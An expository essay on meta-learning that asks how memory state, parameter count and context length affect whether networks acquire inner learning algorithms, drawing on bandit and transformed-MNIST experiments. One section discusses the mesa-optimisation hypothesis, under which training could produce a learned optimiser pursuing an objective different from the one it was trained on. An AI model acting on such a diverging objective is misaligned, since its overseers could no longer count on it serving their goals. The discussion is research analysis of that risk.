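# Memory Size, Architecture and Model Scale as Conditions for Learned Inner Learning Algorithms

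## State, parameters and context length, and why a learned learner might need them

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires its learning method from data rather than from its designers. In one common form, engineers train a single neural network on many tasks, each presented as a sequence of examples. The network scores well only if it does better on later examples than on earlier ones. Its weights are fixed after this meta-training, but its answers may still improve as it receives examples from a new task. A network that improves this way contains its own learning procedure, called an inner learning algorithm. Large language models have a related ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights.

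Whether an inner learning algorithm appears, and how good it gets, could depend on several kinds of size. A network can have more weights, draw on a longer stretch of past input, or carry more information forward from one input to the next. People who talk about "bigger models" tend not to distinguish these sizes, although they can differ by factors of thousands.

### Two levels of learning

The outer level is the familiar one. A base optimiser, usually gradient descent and occasionally an evolutionary search, adjusts the weights over many tasks until the network performs well on average. The inner level starts once the weights are fixed. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write it as a single function:

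(πₜ, mₜ) = f(xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

At each step, the network f takes the latest observation x and its previous memory m, and produces a prediction π and a new memory. Once the base optimiser has chosen f, an old observation can influence a later prediction only through m, so m must hold whatever the network has learned about the current task.

In their smallest example, Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a recurrent design with gates that control what the network keeps) on sequences of ten coin tosses, each from a coin with its own unknown bias. After n tosses with h heads, the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so it needs running totals of tosses and heads. A plot of the trained network's memory states closely resembled the grid of possible head and tail counts, in which head-then-tail and tail-then-head lead to the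 same point because order doesn't affect the prediction. The weights hold the rule, which amounts to counting, and the memory holds the current coin's counts.

### Three quantities that grow differently

The state of a model is everything it carries forward from earlier inputs that can affect its next output. Its parameters are the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterward. Its context length is the number of past inputs it can draw on. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) distinguish state from parameters by whether the memory depends on the input, since state differs from one input to another while parameters stay the same.

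Ordinary training doesn't face this memory limit. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* that when gradient descent fits a network to one dataset, the weights are the learning algorithm's state, and there may be millions of them. An inner learning algorithm can't change the weights, so it can store what it learns only in the network's state, whose size depends on the architecture.

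An LSTM with n units carries forward two vectors of n numbers each. Four sets of connections link every unit to every other, so there are about 4n² recurrent weights. With 1,000 units, the network has 2,000 numbers of state and about 4 million recurrent weights. Doubling the width doubles the state to 4,000 numbers but quadruples the weights to about 16 million, so the ratio of weights to state grows as the network gets wider.

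Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argued that a general learning rule should have few parameters and a large state to hold what it learns. A plain recurrent network has many parameters and a comparatively small state, and they argued that its weights therefore tend to encode solutions to the training tasks instead of a reusable learning method. Their alternative replaces each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM, and all the LSTMs share one set of parameters. The version they tested had about 2,400 parameters and about 257,200 state variables, a ratio of roughly one to a hundred.

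Linear attention, an intermediate case, turns each input into a key (a vector to match against), a value (the content to retrieve) and a query (what to look up now). The model multiplies the key by the value to form a matrix, and adds that matrix to a running total. To read, it multiplies the total by the query. The total's dimensions are key size by value size, however many inputs have gone into it. Mamba, a widely used state space model, has different internals but also a state of fixed size.

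A Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, stores every key and value separately in a key-value cache instead of forming that total. It compares each new query with every stored key. According to Kirsch and colleagues, the size of the resulting state is on the order of key size × number of layers × sequence length.

| Architecture | State | Weights | Effect of a longer input on the state |
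|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with n units | order n | order n² | none |
| Linear attention | key size × value size, for each head and layer | order width², for each layer | none |
| Transformer | key size × layers × inputs so far | order width², for each layer | grows with every input |

Two layers with the same number of parameters can hold very different amounts of state. Suppose a layer has width 1,024 and is divided into 16 heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), with keys and values of 64 numbers each. The matrices that produce its queries, keys, values and outputs contain about 4.2 million weights, whether it uses linear attention or the Transformer's kind. With linear attention, the state stays fixed at 16 × 64 × 64, or 65,536 numbers. The Transformer layer's state grows by 2,048 numbers with each input, so it matches the linear layer's state after 32 inputs and reaches about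 2 million numbers, about thirty times as many, after 1,000.

Hybrid architectures combine attention layers with layers whose state has a fixed size. Jamba has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so its state still grows with the input, but more slowly than if every layer used attention. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) includes Jamba among the 52 architectures it classifies. Other designs limit attention to a fixed window of recent inputs, so their state stops growing once the window is full.

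Lengthening the context therefore has different effects in different models. In a Transformer, the state grows with the context, so an experiment that lengthens the context changes both. An LSTM can process an input of any length, but it has to store information from a longer input in a state of the same size.

### How much state a task needs

A simple count gives a lower limit. Suppose a model sees K distinct examples, each with a label from V possibilities, and suppose the labels are arbitrary, so that nothing about one label helps to predict another. Afterwards someone picks any of the K examples and asks for its label. There are V^K ways the labels could have come out. If two of those ways left the model in the same state, it would give the same answers in both cases. But the two differ on at least one example, and on that example the model would be wrong in one of the cases. A model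 that is always right therefore needs at least V^K distinguishable states, and the number of bits it takes to tell that many apart is

log₂(V^K) = K log₂ V.

For 100 examples with ten possible labels, this comes to 100 × 3.32, or about 332 bits. This figure does not depend on the number of parameters, so a model with a trillion weights and 300 bits of state would still fail on some labelling.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. In their task, the model reads a random string and must then reproduce all of it. Each state leads to one output, so the model can correctly copy at most as many different strings as it has states. If the state holds over one bit less information than the string, the model gets more than half of all possible strings wrong.

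*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of limit by splitting the input between two people. The first runs the network over the first part and passes its state to the second, who runs it over the rest. The state is then a message, and known results on communication give its minimum length. To report the symbol at any requested position in a sequence of N, a recurrent model that stores its state as p-bit numbers needs at least N/p of them. The paper also shows that a recurrent model needs a size proportional to the number of examples to run the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar old one. Nearest neighbour is among the simplest learning algorithms, so the limit applies to inner learning as well as recall.

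They also prove that a two-layer Transformer can run nearest neighbour with a size that grows only with the logarithm of the input. That size excludes the cache, so the limit still applies, and the Transformer needs state for recall as other models do. They acknowledge that the comparison may look unfair, since a Transformer can consult all N input vectors, but defend it by arguing that practitioners compare models at equal parameter counts. Jelassi and colleagues show that, for copying, a suitable Transformer's cache is close to the smallest state that would work.

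A learner that is allowed some mistakes needs less memory, but it still needs some. In Zhou's preprint, a learner with accuracy 1 − ε needs at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits per label. With ten labels and 90 per cent accuracy, that is about 2 bits each, or 200 for the hundred examples. Zhou presents the result as a three-way conflict between recall, compact state and low computation at each step, but the proof uses only the size of the state. Zhou allows a model to avoid the limit by rereading the whole input for each question, but this works only because Zhou doesn't count the stored input as state. Under the definition above, the stored input is part of the state.

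The limit also depends on the labels being arbitrary. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, which take ten bits to record. Prediction requires only the number of heads, which has eleven possible values and fits in under four bits. A task with a lot of regularity may require very little state, and a model that learns well with a small state may simply have been given tasks of that kind.

### Why enough room is not enough

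Eleven 32-bit numbers hold 352 bits, so an LSTM with a dozen units has enough space to store the hundred labels, but we shouldn't expect it to. The model also needs a rule for writing each example into the state and another for reading it back, and these rules can waste most of the space.

A linear attention head can retrieve far less than its memory could hold in principle. A head with keys and values of 64 numbers has a matrix of 4,096 entries, which at 32 bits each could hold over 39,000 ten-way labels. But the head adds everything it stores into the same matrix, so a query returns a blend of all the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match it. The blend is free of interference only if the other keys are at right angles to the query, and in 64 dimensions at most 64 keys can all be at right angles to one another. A model can tolerate some interference, so 64 isn't a hard limit.

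The formula's upper bound is just as loose in Zhou's own worked example. For a small two-layer state space model with a vocabulary of 32 symbols, the bound is 18,724 key-value pairs. The test task draws distinct keys from those 32 symbols, so it can never contain more than 32 pairs, and the bound doesn't constrain it at this size. Measured recall capacity is also well below the theoretical bound.

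Training may also fail to find the rule. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The longest contain about 1,400 bits, which 45 numbers could hold. An LSTM with 40 million parameters has far more state than that, but it still failed to learn the task in the training it was given. Mamba learned it, but needed a hundred times as many examples as the Transformers. According to *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023), researchers in 2001 found that plain recurrent networks failed to meta-learn even simple Boolean functions (rules that combine true-or-false inputs), while the LSTM succeeded. Both kinds of network carry a state, but the LSTM adds gating.

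A bigger state doesn't help with every task. Bhattamishra and colleagues give the example of checking whether brackets balance when the nesting has a maximum depth. A recurrent network of constant size can do this for inputs of any length, while a one-layer Transformer must grow in proportion to the input. The checker has to track how the brackets nest, but it never needs to look up an arbitrary earlier item. The counting bound gives a reason to expect that state will matter a good deal for inner learning, and Kirsch and colleagues later found that state size predicted performance better than parameter count. But the bound doesn't determine how much state a trained model will need.

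### The conditions in "Risks from Learned Optimization"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked under what conditions training will produce a model that is itself an optimiser. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and they see it as a safety concern because it might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Some of their conditions concern the task, and they expect varied environments to favour mesa-optimisers. Others concern the model and the algorithm that trains it, which they call the base optimiser.

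The first of these is reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which should improve performance. A mesa-optimiser might perform very well once complete but still be out of reach if most of its machinery has to be in place before any of it helps.

Model capacity is the range of algorithms that a model can express. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that a wider range is more likely to include a mesa-optimiser, and they give recurrent networks as an example of a wide range. A model's size also limits how complex a function it can represent, and they expect this limit to push training towards compressed solutions, of which a mesa-optimiser may be one. On this account, extra parameters could make a mesa-optimiser more likely by allowing more algorithms, but less likely by reducing the pressure to compress. In the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for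 AI safety research, they treat these separately, calling the range of algorithms "algorithmic range" and listing the size limit among the biases towards simplicity.

Inductive biases make a training process favour some solutions over others. A bias towards short descriptions should favour mesa-optimisers, since a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of all the behaviour it generates. A bias towards fast computation should make them less likely, because it rewards working out good rules of thumb during training instead of searching at run time.

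Statefulness, the last of the four, is the ability to save information and recall it later. Hubinger and colleagues value it because a model that can store intermediate results can spread a long computation over many steps, while a model without state must finish the whole computation before each output. The counting bound concerns a different use of memory, which is to record what the data have revealed. A recurrent network stores both kinds of information in the same vector. Hubinger and colleagues also imagined a network that could keep its state from one episode to the next, and in 2019 they called such an architecture "completely hypothetical".

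Hubinger and colleagues describe the four conditions as theoretical considerations, and none was an experimental finding. They say they chose not to give concrete examples because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They note that "optimizer" has no precise general definition, which would make it hard to check whether a given network qualified. The conditions are best read as a list of things to vary in an experiment. They come with no quantities and do not rank state against parameter count.

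An inner learning algorithm and a mesa-optimiser are different things, though one network can contain both. Kirsch and colleagues count a procedure as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as it receives more data, which can be checked by plotting accuracy against the number of examples. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents, and they insist that behaviour alone doesn't establish this internal structure. The coin predictor learns, but it only needs to keep two totals, which takes no search. A chess network that ran a tree search before each move and kept nothing from one game to the next would be a mesa-optimiser that learns nothing about its opponent. A network that fitted a small model to the examples in its context, by minimising an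 error it computed internally, would be both. Learning curves can show that a network learns but not whether it searches, which is why forum writers have disagreed over whether meta-trained recurrent networks are mesa-optimisers.

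## Small recurrent networks that learned to play bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines ("arms"), each paying out with its own unknown probability. A player with a fixed number of pulls has to divide them between trying unfamiliar arms, which may turn out better, and pulling the best arm found so far. Statisticians have good algorithms for this problem, and for some versions they know the optimal strategy. This makes bandits convenient for finding an inner learning algorithm, because we can measure how well it plays and work out how much it needs to remember.

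Two groups trained recurrent networks on bandits in 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind used an LSTM with 48 units in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues used 256 gated recurrent units in *RL²*. A gated recurrent unit is simpler than an LSTM unit and carries forward one number instead of two.

In both cases the base optimiser was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It adjusted the network's weights to increase the reward earned and never supplied the correct action. For each game, the training program drew a new bandit and cleared the network's state. At every step the network received its previous action and the resulting reward, then picked an arm. Because the score was the total reward for the game, a network that used its early pulls to find the better arm would outscore one that always played the same way. After training, both groups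 fixed the weights and tested the networks on new bandits.

### Results against the standard algorithms

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, with the two payout probabilities drawn independently. They measured regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better arm. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm given the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The network did somewhat worse than Gittins indices, the optimal method when future rewards count for less than present ones. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may have done worse. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, it played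 at chance.

Duan and colleagues varied the numbers of arms and pulls. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for four of their nine settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
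| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could beat the Gittins method in short games because that method assumes an endless game and Duan and colleagues used approximations to it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did clearly worse. To find out why, they trained the same architecture to imitate recorded Gittins play, which gave it the right action at each step, and it then matched the Gittins method. The architecture and its 256 numbers of state were therefore adequate, and the problem was the reinforcement learning that had set the weights.

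### Why so little state was enough

The network of Wang and colleagues carried 96 numbers from one pull to the next, two for each LSTM unit. The game requires much less. Suppose arm 1 pays with probability p₁ and arm 2 with probability p₂, and the player has seen s₁ successes and f₁ failures on arm 1, and s₂ and f₂ on arm 2. Given the arms pulled, the probability of that series of payouts is

p₁^s₁ × (1 − p₁)^f₁ × p₂^s₂ × (1 − p₂)^f₂.

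As with the coin tosses, the order of the results doesn't matter. Two histories with the same four counts support the same beliefs about both arms and leave the same number of pulls, so the best next move is also the same. Statisticians call the counts a sufficient statistic because the rest of the history adds no information about the arms.

The counts are also enough to guide exploration. An arm with one success and one failure has the same estimated payout rate, one half, as an arm with fifty of each. But the first arm could easily pay out 80 per cent of the time, and the second almost certainly doesn't, so a good player will prefer to try the first.

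After 100 pulls, the four counts add up to 100, which they can do in 103 × 102 × 101 / 6 = 176,851 ways. Since log₂ 176,851 is about 17.4, 18 bits are enough to store them. A full record of the game would take two bits for each pull (which arm, and whether it gave a reward), or 200 bits. The network's 96 numbers, at 32 bits each, hold 3,072 bits. The space the counts need grows slowly with the length of the game, and after 1,000 pulls they take 27.3 bits, while the full record takes 2,000. Arbitrary labels, by contrast, can't be condensed this way.

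Some of the other task families need even less memory. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always add up to one, so a success on one arm gives the same information as a failure on the other. When the probabilities are always 0.25 and 0.75, the odds that arm 1 is better are 3^d, where d is the number of observations that favour arm 1 minus the number that favour arm 2. The whole history reduces to d, which takes under 7 bits to store after 100 pulls.

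Networks trained on linked arms performed about as well as the Gittins method on such bandits, and better than a network trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms. We would expect this from a network that kept only something like d, since d can't represent two good arms or two bad ones. But Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour here, not what the state contained.

Their eleven-armed bandit requires a harder decision but even less memory. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the exact amount identifies the arm that pays 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, accepting an expected payout of 0.55 instead of 1.4, and then pulled the best arm for the rest of the game. It had to remember only which of ten arms paid 5, which takes 3.3 bits.

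In another family of games, the payout probabilities drifted during play, quickly in some games and slowly in others. Old results become less informative as the probabilities drift, so plain counts aren't enough, and a good player must also estimate how fast the probabilities are changing. The network beat Thompson sampling, UCB and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted that rule to the network's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in the fast-changing games, although the network's weights were the same in all games.

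The largest bandit in Duan and colleagues' experiments has 50 arms, and tracking it requires 100 counts, two per arm. After 500 pulls, these counts fit in about 383 bits, while the network's state has 8,192 bits at 32-bit precision. This is consistent with the success of the imitation test. It is less clear whether the network had enough memory for their random decision problems, in which actions also move the player between ten situations. With five actions available in each situation, an exact summary consists of 500 transition counts and 50 reward totals, more than twice as many numbers as the network's state held. The network scored higher than every reference algorithm over 10 rounds (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best) but below the best of them over 100 rounds (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the outer training, which gets harder as games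 get longer. They report no imitation test for these problems, so a shortage of usable state remains a possible cause.

### What the state contained

Good play suggests that a network keeps something like the counts, but it doesn't show how. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared both the behavior and the internal workings of networks with those of ideal agents. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long and simple enough to compute the Bayes-optimal solution, which does best on average over the distribution the tasks are drawn from. They trained ten LSTM-based networks on each task. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agent.

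To compare the agents internally, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same inputs and reduced the network's state to as many dimensions as the ideal agent's statistics had, between two and four. They then trained a small separate network to translate one agent's state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state led to the same outputs. Translation from the trained network to the ideal agent worked very well, but the reverse sometimes gave the wrong outputs. They suspect that the trained network keeps distinctions the ideal agent drops, such as the difference between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Training rewards good predictions but doesn't penalize redundant memory, so the state can be sufficient without being as small as possible.

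In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often recover the ideal agent's statistics about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. A recurrent network with random weights and 512 numbers of state maps almost every short history to a different state, so a trained decoder can extract the counts. But the untrained network has no way of using them. The evidence for a learned algorithm therefore comes from the match in states and outputs together, not just from finding the statistics in the state.

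Their preliminary tests of network width bear more directly on how much state a learner needs. Three units per layer would in principle be enough for the prediction tasks, whose statistics have at most three dimensions. But the smallest networks took longer to train and improved less steadily, so Mikulik and colleagues settled on 32 units, which gives 64 numbers of state. They used 256 units for the bandits. Extra width apparently helps the base optimiser find the algorithm, even when the finished algorithm doesn't need it. But a wider LSTM also has many more weights, so we can't tell from these tests whether the extra state helped.

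They also tried networks with no recurrent state, which saw only a fixed window of recent observations. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the whole game restored almost all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off below the LSTM's, even though the networks had every observation available.

For these narrow families, the state a learner needs depends on the family's sufficient statistics, with some allowance for redundancy and easier training. A small state can summarize thousands of pulls if they all bear on a few unknown quantities. Other families have much larger statistics. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks on sequences whose source changes without notice. An exact predictor must keep separate counts for every possible time of the last change,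 so its statistics grow with the sequence. Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers all learned to approximate the known optimal algorithms accurately, which suggests that a fixed-size state can sometimes replace a growing one.

### The claim that three conditions are sufficient

Wang and colleagues in Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind concluded from their 2016 experiments that this kind of meta-learning is "almost certain" to occur if a network has memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. In a 2018 paper that proposed the brain's prefrontal cortex as an example, the group went further and called those three conditions jointly sufficient. Many AI safety researchers encountered the claim in 2020 through a summary of an interview in which Botvinick described a second learning algorithm emerging "out of thin air".

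The three conditions are not sufficient. The network that received no reward information had memory, reinforcement learning and related tasks, but it played at chance. Wang and colleagues include the previous action and reward among their "three ingredients", and treat memory as part of the choice of a recurrent network. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory that persists over time, and a distribution of tasks.

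The essay argues that ordinary reinforcement learning nearly always meets these conditions. Even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position. An agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings, for example by arranging objects in a way it can read later. A measure of the network's state would not include this external memory.

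Memory, related tasks and reward information don't guarantee a good learner. Wang and colleagues gave networks all three in a task adapted from one that the psychologist Harry Harlow had given to monkeys. The network sees two unfamiliar images, and the same one is rewarded throughout the game, so a player who understands the rule chooses correctly from the second trial on. With the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached maximum performance with two stacked LSTMs and 26 per cent with one. In later experiments, an LSTM did poorly on image tasks, and plain recurrent networks failed in a varied 3D world.

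The theory also has conditions. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal learner if the network is expressive enough and training fully converges. Small bandits come close to satisfying both conditions. Neither the group's conditions nor Conjecture's mention an amount of memory, and because the tasks in the 2016 experiments need only 18 bits, those experiments were unlikely to reveal that the amount could matter.

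### Learning, search and control

Some readers took the bandit results as evidence that mesa-optimisers arise easily. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the results follow from basic reinforcement learning theory. He reasoned that the best policy for an unknown bandit depends on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies for simple problems, so we should expect a trained network to use past rewards, much as we expect a network trained to play Pong to use the ball's position. Shah was willing to call this learning, and even a separate learning algorithm, but he complained that people had changed their minds about mesa-optimisation because of a result that they could have predicted and that gave almost no evidence about search.

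Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about the networks' internal structure. He also argued that a network must do some learning of its own if good play depends on what happens during the game, because the base optimiser can use a reward only after the network has acted.

Shah's argument seems right for bandits, and the calculation of the counts supports it. A network with 96 numbers of state could almost certainly keep a few tallies, and a network that kept none could not have played well. The result is still useful because it shows that training found the tallies and a near-optimal way to use them, which having room for them didn't guarantee.

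Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, separated two things that people had called mesa-optimisation. In mesa-search, the learned model searches internally among alternatives, which is how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser. In mesa-control, the model steers towards good results without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does. Demski thought that a learned reinforcement learning algorithm could be worrying even if it only did mesa-control, because it might adapt to new situations and behave in unanticipated ways.

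In one of the 2016 experiments, a network's choices looked like evidence of search, but Wang and colleagues suspected that it wasn't planning at all. The experiment used the "two-step task" from neuroscience, in which each of two actions usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other one, and one of the second stages gives rewards much more often. If an action leads to its unusual destination and the player is rewarded there, a player who simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while a player who plans ahead will switch, because the other action reaches that destination more often. The network switched, but it could have done so without looking ahead during play. If its state recorded which second stage was giving more rewards, its weights could link that record directly to the right action.

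The ideal bandit player works in a similar way. Mikulik and colleagues computed the Gittins indices in advance, so during the game their Bayes-optimal agent only had to update its counts and look up which arm had the higher index. A network that behaves almost exactly like this agent may also have finished its optimisation before the game starts, so near-optimal play in these bandits is not evidence of mesa-search.

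Results from mazes are harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues trained a network to find a target in small 3D mazes, with two attempts at each. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. The writer who had summarised Botvinick's interview found it hard to imagine how a network could do this without something that deserved to be called search. Duan and colleagues didn't examine how the network chose its routes, and remembering the target's location would account for much of the improvement.

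Conjecture accepts that an inner reinforcement learning algorithm isn't a search or planning procedure, but argues that larger systems will probably learn to plan. The argument rests mainly on the formula for ideal action under uncertainty, which averages the best action in each possible world, weighted by how likely that world is. A network could approximate this average by simulating a few likely worlds and computing the best action in each, which would look much like planning. The essay concedes that a network might instead learn rules of thumb that approximate the whole average at once.

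## The experiment that varied state size and parameter count across architectures

Testing whether the amount of memory matters requires tasks with much more to remember than the bandits of 2016, and models in which state size and parameter count don't rise together. Kirsch and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and found that state size predicts learning better than parameter count. They also found that even a network with a large state has to train on thousands of different tasks.

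### Thousands of tasks from one set of images

Kirsch and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. To make a new task, they represented each image as a list x of N pixel values and multiplied it by a random N × N matrix A, the same one for every image in the task. They also shuffled the ten labels with a random permutation ρ, so in one task every 3 might be labeled 7 and every 7 labeled 1. An image x with label y became the example (Ax, ρ(y)).

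The transformed images look like noise, but a learner can still tell them apart. The program draws each entry of the matrix A from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N, which on average preserves the squared distance between two images. For images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, N is 3,072, and a squared distance typically changes by about √(2/3,072), or 2.6 per cent. Two similar images of a 3 therefore stay similar, so a learner can label a new image by comparing it with earlier ones. It can't rely on having learned what a 3 looks like, because an unfamiliar task has a new matrix and one of 3,628,800 possible orderings of the ten labels.

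The network receives 100 examples of one task in sequence. At each step it gets a transformed image, along with the label of the previous image, and predicts the current image's label. The base optimiser adjusts the weights θ to reduce

J(θ) = E_D [ Σⱼ ℓ( f_θ(D₁:ⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), yⱼ ) ], with j running from 1 to 100.

D₁:ⱼ₋₁ stands for the labelled examples before step j, and E_D for the average over tasks. The penalty ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. On an unfamiliar task, the first prediction can only be a guess and has a penalty of about ln 10, or 2.3. Every later prediction counts equally towards the total, so the network does best if it learns the task from as few examples as possible.

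### From memorising to learning

Kirsch and colleagues trained Transformers on between one and 2²⁴ (about 17 million) tasks. They measured how much a trained network learned from its context by subtracting its accuracy on the first image of a sequence from its accuracy on the last.

With few training tasks, the networks memorised them. They could label the first image of a familiar task correctly without any examples, so the rest of the sequence did not help. With more tasks, they improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from training. This is task identification, in which the network uses the examples to identify which of its known tasks it has been given. With enough tasks, the networks also improved on new transformations of MNIST and on other image collections. A network trained only on digits learned to sort the clothing in Fashion-MNIST as well as one trained on clothing. Training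 on clothing and testing on digits also worked, though with a larger loss of accuracy.

The comparison models were ordinary classifiers that received one image at a time and so had no examples to learn from. The number of tasks a classifier could handle rose in proportion to its size, as one would expect if each weight stores a fixed amount of information. A wide enough Transformer could handle any number of tasks of this kind once it had learned to use the examples.

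The change to general learning came at 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks in the main experiment, but this threshold varied with the setup. In separate runs with a narrower Transformer, Kirsch and colleagues first saw general learning at about 6,000 tasks. With Fashion-MNIST, networks still memorised at 2¹⁴ tasks and learned generally at 2¹⁶.

Near the threshold, chance determines which of the two solutions a run learns. Kirsch and colleagues trained the narrower Transformer from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks, and almost every run fell into one of two distinct groups. The memorising runs got worse as the number of tasks grew, because the same weights had to store more tasks. A general learning procedure needs the same capacity however many tasks there are, so at some point it becomes the better solution. Some runs learned it once there were about 6,000 tasks, and all of them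 did with larger numbers.

A Transformer trained on ten thousand tasks learns new tasks, but the same Transformer trained on only ten does not, even though it has the same amount of state. Learning new tasks therefore requires both diverse training tasks and enough state.

### The loss plateau

More tasks also make training harder. With 2¹⁶ tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss stayed near 2.3, the level of pure guessing, for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau the loss on unseen tasks rose, which suggests the network was memorising small accidental biases in its training tasks. The gradients, which the optimiser uses to update each weight, were tiny everywhere except in the last layer.

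This looks like the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described. The network may get no benefit from storing examples or from comparing new images with them until it can do both. Kirsch and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found three ways to shorten the plateau.

One way to shorten the plateau is to train on more tasks at each step. The number of steps the network spent on the plateau fell as a power law of this batch size. But with larger batches, the network had to process more tasks in total before it left the plateau, so they save time only on hardware that can process the tasks in parallel.

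Another way to shorten the plateau is to change the optimiser. The experiments used Adam, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradients on the plateau were so small that this constant kept the updates small too. Reducing the constant cut the length of the plateau by more than half but caused some instability. Using only the sign of each averaged gradient had a similar effect.

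The third remedy was the most effective. Kirsch and colleagues gave part of every batch the same fixed order of labels, which the network could memorise. The network then went from memorising to general learning without the plateau. They suggest that natural data such as language may contain easy parts that help in the same way.

The number of tasks can therefore be too high as well as too low for a given amount of training. In runs of 50,000 steps without the fixed labels, networks with too few tasks memorised them, and networks with too many were still on the plateau at the end. Longer training might have moved the second group off the plateau, but it didn't stop the first from memorising. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on 2¹⁴ Fashion-MNIST tasks for up to 200,000 steps, with strong penalties on large weights, and the networks still memorised the tasks.

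### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

After training on transformed MNIST, each method saw 99 labelled examples of a new task and had to label the hundredth. Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | Random | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 37.89% | 100.00% | 14.84% | 10.16% |
| MAML | 53.71% | 48.44% | 36.33% | 99.80% | 17.38% | 11.33% |
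| VSML | 79.04% | 68.49% | 54.69% | 100.00% | 24.09% | 17.45% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 18.10% | 58.72% | 12.11% | 11.07% |
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 53.39% | 100.00% | 19.40% | 14.58% |

KMNIST contains Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 small photographs and SVHN house numbers. The "random" tasks have only ten images, made of random pixels with random labels, which repeat throughout the sequence. The gradient descent in the first row trains a one-layer network from scratch and updates it after each example. MAML does the same but starts from meta-trained weights. Each figure is based on 768 predictions (three training runs, 16 tasks, 16 sequences), so sampling error alone could shift many of them by two or three points, which is far less than the LSTM's deficit.

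VSML, short for Variable Shared Meta Learning, is Kirsch and Schmidhuber's design with a tiny LSTM in place of each weight. The LSTM between input a and output b updates its own state s by a rule f whose weights θ are the same for every link:

s_ab ← f_θ(s_ab, m_a, m′_b)

The forward message m_a carries information from the input side, and the backward message m′_b carries information from the output side, including the error of the last prediction. Gradient descent combines the same two kinds of information to update an ordinary weight. Kirsch reports in his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), that a VSML network can learn to carry out backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, purely by updating its state.

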